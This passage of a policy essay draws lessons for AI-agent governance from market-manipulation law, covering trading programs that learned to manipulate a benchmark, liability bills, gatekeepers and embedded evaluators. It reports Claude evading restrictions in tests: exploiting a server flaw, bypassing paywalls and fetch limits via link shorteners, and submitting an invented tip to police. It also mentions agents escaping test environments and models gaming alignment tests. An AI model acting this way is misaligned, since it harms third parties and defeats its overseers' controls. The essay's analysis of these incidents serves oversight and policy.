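The programs in the experiment learned this kind of strategy with profit as their only goal. The researchers trained them with two methods, one that selects from a fixed set of actions and one that can choose any value in a range. Both methods produced trading that would probably count as illegal manipulation if a person had planned it.

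Whoever is on the other side of the contract bears most of the loss. Other traders in the market can gain from the program's losing trades, so they have little reason to report it. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) found that the total gains from trading fell once they left the contract out. The other traders in the simulation followed simple strategies and did not learn to respond, so the program's task may have been easier than in a real market.

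### Manipulation without a human plan

To prove manipulation under US law, a regulator must generally show both a manipulative act and intent. Coscia's instructions revealed his intent, but the only instruction in the benchmark experiment was to make a profit, which is lawful. The program learned to move the price without being told to, and its developers might not have noticed.

The same series of trades could therefore be illegal if a trader planned it but hard to prosecute if a program learned it. However, if managers monitoring the program saw it lose money on trades that moved the benchmark and profit from the contract two days in a row, their decision to leave it running might count as evidence of intent. The intent test could then give firms a reason not to look closely at how their programs make money.

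In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that would remove the need to prove intent. Anyone who used an AI system would be responsible for its violations of securities law unless they had taken "reasonable steps to prevent" them. Rauterberg describes this as close to a negligence standard, under which liability depends on whether someone was careful enough.

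A court would then ask, for example, whether the firm had tested the program for benchmark manipulation before using it and whether it had limited the program's trading while the benchmark was being set. The SEC's case against Knight Capital depended on a similar question.

Firms would probably ask regulators to list the "reasonable steps". A firm could then complete every listed step and still run a program that manipulates prices in a way the list doesn't cover.

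Rauterberg also expects regulators to rely less on punishing individuals and more on supervision, with lighter penalties that don't depend on intent. AI systems may act too quickly and too often for regulators to investigate each case. Lighter penalties are easier to justify without proof of intent, but they deter firms only if regulators detect violations more often.

### Claude on real websites

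Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, provides evidence from outside a simulator. It covers four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal use:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
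- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one submission was an invented tip to the police. Anthropic said that the actions had minimal effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. In those incidents, Anthropic found that its models had never strayed from their assigned exercises.

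The shortened links most closely resemble a trader's exploit. If a tool checks only the address it receives, a shortened link can pass the check and still lead to a page the tool would otherwise refuse to open. Running commands on someone else's server or sending the police an invented tip goes well beyond reading a rule too literally.

These cases show that a deployed model can put finishing a task ahead of respecting a restriction, but they don't show why. In the simulations, researchers controlled the reward and could compare trained models with untrained ones. That comparison isn't possible with a list of incidents, so reward hacking during training is only one possible explanation. The list also can't show how often Claude stopped when it met a restriction.

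Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automatic check for attempts to escape a test environment or signs of unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But the check could easily miss a false form submitted by a model that already has permission to use the web, because submitting it doesn't require an escape.

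## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

An exchange deals with programs that can do little more than send, change and cancel orders, whereas Claude could write anything into the form on the police website that received its invented tip. AI agents carry out tasks by browsing websites, filling in forms, sending messages and spending money, so most institutions that deal with them will be in a position more like the police's than an exchange's.

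Two hypothetical institutions help test how far the lessons from exchanges apply to AI agents. One is an online marketplace where agents run shops for small businesses. The other is a city office that issues building permits and pays housing benefits, where agents apply on residents' behalf.

### What an exchange has that other institutions lack

| Feature | Stock exchange | Online marketplace | Permit and benefits office |
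|---|---|---|---|
| Registered members | Brokers join and answer for their customers' orders | Sellers register, but their agents usually don't | Applicants give their names, but nobody registers their agents |
| Time-stamped records | Every order, change and cancellation | Listings, messages and sales on its own site | Applications and decisions, but not how anyone prepared them |
| Narrow set of actions | Yes | No, since sellers also write descriptions, answer complaints and ask for reviews | No, since applicants can send any text or document |
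| Measurable profit | Dollars per trade | Sales are easy to measure, harm to buyers less so | Payments are easy to measure, effects on neighbors are not |
| A machine it can reprogram | Yes, usually after filing a rule change | Yes, often without asking anyone | Forms and queues, but usually not the law on who qualifies |

The marketplace has most of these features in a weaker form. Suppose it promotes sellers who ship 95% of their orders within a day, and counts an order as shipped when the seller prints a postage label. An agent told to increase sales prints every label right away and leaves the parcels in the warehouse for three days. The marketplace can respond overnight by counting an order as shipped only when the carrier first scans the parcel. The agent may then switch to a carrier that scans promptly but delivers slowly, and the marketplace will need the carrier's records to notice.

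The city office is in a harder position. Suppose it approves renovations costing less than $50,000 without a public hearing. An agent asked to get quick approval for a $120,000 project files three applications for $40,000 each. The office could add together all applications for the same address, as options exchanges do with orders from accounts that share an owner, but the city council might have to change the law first. Someone would also have to decide whether a new roof and a new kitchen count as one project.

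Agents could also overload an office with applications, even if every applicant were honest. If each application takes a clerk half an hour, ten clerks can check 160 in an eight-hour day. Agents make applying almost effortless, so the office might receive 400, and its checks would get worse. An exchange's computers can process millions of messages, and the exchange can expel a member who abuses its systems, but a city can't refuse to consider a family's benefit claim because the family used a badly behaved agent.

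### Why finance may be a poor model

Sceptics can object that trading firms are few, mostly licensed and all want money, while agents may soon act for almost anyone and for almost any purpose. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a related argument about laws that sort AI into risk categories. Such laws are defensible in a fairly closed system with tightly regulated participants, but in open systems companies adapt to the categories. They may split a high-risk product into parts or rename it, and the harm moves to where fewer people are watching.

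Manipulators share the aim of making money, so a regulator who suspects manipulation can start with whoever profited from it. An AI agent applying for a permit, by contrast, may be trying to save its user time, hide a neighbor's objection, or satisfy a measure that its training rewarded and its user doesn't know about.

The trading cases only partly fit this picture of finance. Suyun Gu and most of the SOES bandits were customers, not licensed professionals. They could reach the market only through brokers, and brokers froze Gu's accounts, so licensed intermediaries may have mattered more than licensed traders.

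Finance is best treated as an easy case. Even with complete records, a narrow set of actions and the power to reprogram the machine, exchanges and the SEC took more than five years to get an accurate description of Hide Not Slide into the rules. Remedies that failed under those conditions are unlikely to work on general agents, and those that succeeded still need to be tested without them. The marketplace has one advantage over an exchange, because it can usually change its rules without asking a regulator.

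### Change the mechanism

A rule-maker can sometimes remove the reward for an exploit instead of trying to identify the people who use it. When the NASD cut the maximum SOES order for everyone, the bandits could not avoid the limit by passing as another kind of trader. Frequent batch auctions would similarly make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless.

The city office could use the same idea for appointments. Suppose it releases 100 appointments at 9 a.m. and agents take them all within a second. If the office delayed every request by the same short time, the agents would still get there first. A lottery among everyone who asks before noon would remove the advantage of speed. With 400 applicants, each would have a 25% chance.

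But if one agent enters the appointment lottery under 200 false names, bringing the total to 600 entries, it can expect to win about 33 of the 100 appointments, and each other applicant's chance falls to about 17%. The lottery works only if the office can tell who is applying, just as random delays on an exchange work only if traders can't send duplicate orders.

The strongest objection to changing the mechanism is that the change affects everyone. The smaller SOES limit hurt ordinary investors too, and a lottery doesn't help a tenant who needs an appointment before an eviction. General agents also have more ways around a change than traders did. After Claude got around restrictions, Anthropic could cut off live web access in its internal evaluations because those tests could run without it. A customer who wants an agent to book a flight can't cut off the agent's web access. This lesson therefore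 carries over best to a single step that the institution controls, such as a queue or a payment.

### Pair exact rules with an outcome check

An exact rule gives a program clear instructions, and a check on outcomes can catch harm that the rule's text missed. Britain's financial regulator could punish Citigroup for its bond trades because it had broad principles as well as specific rules. In Xufeng He's simulated markets, nearly all the benefit of extra checks came from looking for harm to consumers. The marketplace could keep its carrier-scan rule and also review any seller whose parcels take seven days to arrive when similar sellers' parcels take three.

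The European Union has already carried some trading law over to AI. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, compares the trading rules in MiFID II with the AI Act and finds that the Act's risk management duties for systems it classes as high-risk largely follow those rules, but in more detail.

| Subject | Algorithmic trading under MiFID II | High-risk AI under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
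| Testing | Not in live markets | Allowed in real conditions if the developer meets certain requirements |
| Training data | Mostly left to firms | Must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible |
| Documents | Some details of strategies and controls, for regulators | A full technical file covering purpose, design and monitoring |
| Remaining risk | No "acceptable" level of manipulation | Some acceptable risk |
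| Human control | Staff must be able to stop trading at once | Staff must also be able to interpret the system's output |

MiFID II looked detailed compared with the CFTC's three principles, but Azzutti calls it "outcome-based" because regulators judge a trading program mainly by what it does in the market. Firms largely assess their own compliance. Azzutti argues that this approach is too weak for programs that learn, since regulators may not understand a program's behavior even after seeing it. The AI Act adds duties on how developers build AI systems. Both trading law and AI law have moved toward regulating outcomes and development together, though trading law started with outcomes and AI law with development.

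The AI Act does not class trading programs as high-risk, partly because legislators were not aiming at purely financial harm. Azzutti proposes grading each trading program by its methods, what it can do in the market and the damage it could cause, and applying stricter duties only to the riskier ones. A firm could try to get a lower grade by splitting one program into a part that predicts prices and a part that places orders, so regulators would have to grade the two together.

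Nobody can yet say whether the AI Act's extra detail works better. An amendment postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

An outcome check also needs a reliable measure of the outcome, and an optimizer may learn to satisfy that measure too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies report their models' scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend), but that training may have taught the models to game the tests. She also says there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Outcomes are easier to check in the marketplace, where buyers soon complain about late parcels, than in construction, where the harm from an unsafe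 building may take years to appear.

### Require identity and logs

A marketplace could record which agent set each price and who was responsible for it, much as the Consolidated Audit Trail connects one customer's orders across brokers. Suppose 50 sellers raise the price of the same heater one evening. From the sellers' names alone, the marketplace would see only 50 separate businesses. If it learns from these records that 45 of them used the same agent, it can investigate whether that agent coordinated the increase or whether a supplier had raised its prices.

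Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a more elaborate system for AI in finance:

- Controls beside each model would react within milliseconds.
- Each firm would combine the data from its own models and enforce its policies.
- Regulators would run monitoring agents that look for patterns across many firms.
- Independent auditors would check the rest.

The paper illustrates the design with trading agents that learn to spoof without being instructed to. The regulators' agents would work from anonymized data, which could reveal a pattern but not who was behind it. To discover that two accounts had one owner, as in the Afshar case, a regulator would still have to get names from the firms, and the firms would have to know who really owned the accounts.

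The strongest objections are cost and privacy. The audit trail was slow to build and is still expensive to run. A log of a family's conversations with its benefits agent could include medical records and details of domestic violence. The office could limit the log to the forms and documents the agent sent, but it would then lose much of the evidence of why the agent sent them.

Identity rules are also easiest for honest people to follow. If a resident's agent fills in the web form exactly as the resident would, the office may not know an agent was involved. Requiring account holders to prove their identity would do more to prevent the false lottery entries than asking every agent to identify itself as an agent.

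### Place duties on the gatekeeper

The Market Access Rule requires a broker to check orders before they reach an exchange, no matter who devised the strategy. For an AI agent, several parties could do this checking, including the company that developed the model, the business that sells the agent and the website where it acts.

A proposal in Congress would put more of the responsibility on developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and as of December 4 it was not law. It appears to be the same proposal as in a November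 19 press release, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Liability for unintended actions would avoid the problem of proving a program's intent. But it applies only after the harm, whereas the Market Access Rule requires a check beforehand. Even the prospect of a huge loss did not make Knight Capital install the missing check. So developers might need both a duty to test and the threat of liability.

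The strongest objection is that an agent may have no gatekeeper. A trader needs a broker to reach an exchange, but anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and have it use a public website. Gatekeepers may also turn away people they should serve. Suppose a developer earns $20 a month from a benefits claimant, and a wrong claim would cost it $5,000. If the chance of a wrong claim is above 0.4% a month, the developer loses money on average and has reason to stop handling benefits claims.

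A dispute in the EU concerns when a gatekeeper's duties begin. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the AI Act did not apply to such testing because it exempts research (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

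Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they planned a contained test, and the Act's definition of real-world testing helps them because it refers to trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Their critics can reply that, whatever the plan was, the agents acted on real computers belonging to other people. The Commission has not yet settled the question. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission intended to open formal investigations as soon as this month.

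Trading law mostly avoids this argument. MiFID II keeps tests out of live markets, and the Market Access Rule covers every order a broker's systems send to an exchange. An AI law could likewise impose duties whenever an agent reaches someone else's system, whether or not the activity was research.

### Keep those who profit from controlling a rule alone

Market makers largely wrote the definition that kept their opponents out of SOES, and Direct Edge designed its order ranking in private with the firms that would benefit. Both groups had useful knowledge, but nobody with a different interest had enough information to challenge them.

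AI companies have begun to admit outsiders, on terms the companies set. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some was commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

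METR published two reports on November 5, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could still publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic under these terms.

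METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to report the redactions and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. Cotra's objection applies here too, because a field without settled methods needs other researchers to see the evidence and argue about it.

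Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the arrangement might be worse than nothing because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't revoke its examiners' access. METR's November findings count against the strongest version of this criticism, but not against the point about revocable access.

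OpenAI's terms are narrower in some respects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four assessors in November, and argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

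The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not need a company's permission, but their funding would depend on Congress. The CFTC's recent staff losses show how quickly a regulator can shrink. Anthropic says it will propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Companies also help write the laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes a draft bill that Anthropic gave lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and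 report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

A company that chooses its own evaluator could still replace a strict one the following year. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic replied that the bill contains sensible policies the company has advocated openly since June.

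Companies with a stake in the rules often know the most, which is the best objection to keeping them at a distance. IEX, for example, profits from its price-prediction formula and keeps improving it. Legislators who ignored AI companies would probably write worse rules. But IEX publishes its formula, and Citadel could challenge it in court. METR's readers have no comparable way to test the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

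### Test a rule before adopting it

Rule-makers could also use AI to look for exploits while a rule is still a draft. Paz recommends simulating how companies might respond to a regulation before it takes effect, mainly to reveal side effects rather than to predict exact results. Xufeng He's simulated market is one example. A rule-making office could run Liu and colleagues' loophole search on the wording of its draft.

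Suppose the city office drafts a rule that counts all applications for one address within 12 months as a single project. A model asked to get large renovations approved quickly might suggest waiting 13 months, putting half the work in a co-owner's name, or describing a new kitchen as repairs. Staff could decide that the wait is harmless, close the gap for co-owners, and define repairs more carefully. Testing a draft this way would probably have exposed the gap in the NASD's 1988 definition of a day trade.

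A test that finds no loopholes would not show that a rule is safe, because the trained model in Liu and colleagues' experiment missed many known ones. The model also often failed to recognize its own exploits, so people would have to read the plans. An office would also have to decide whether to publish the plans. That would let residents comment on the fixes, but it would also give other people's agents a list of ideas to try.

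Applicants would have the advantage of going last. Once the rule is public, they can run the same search with a newer model and keep their findings secret. The office would have to repeat its test whenever much stronger models appeared, and it would need the power to amend the rule quickly when the test found a loophole.
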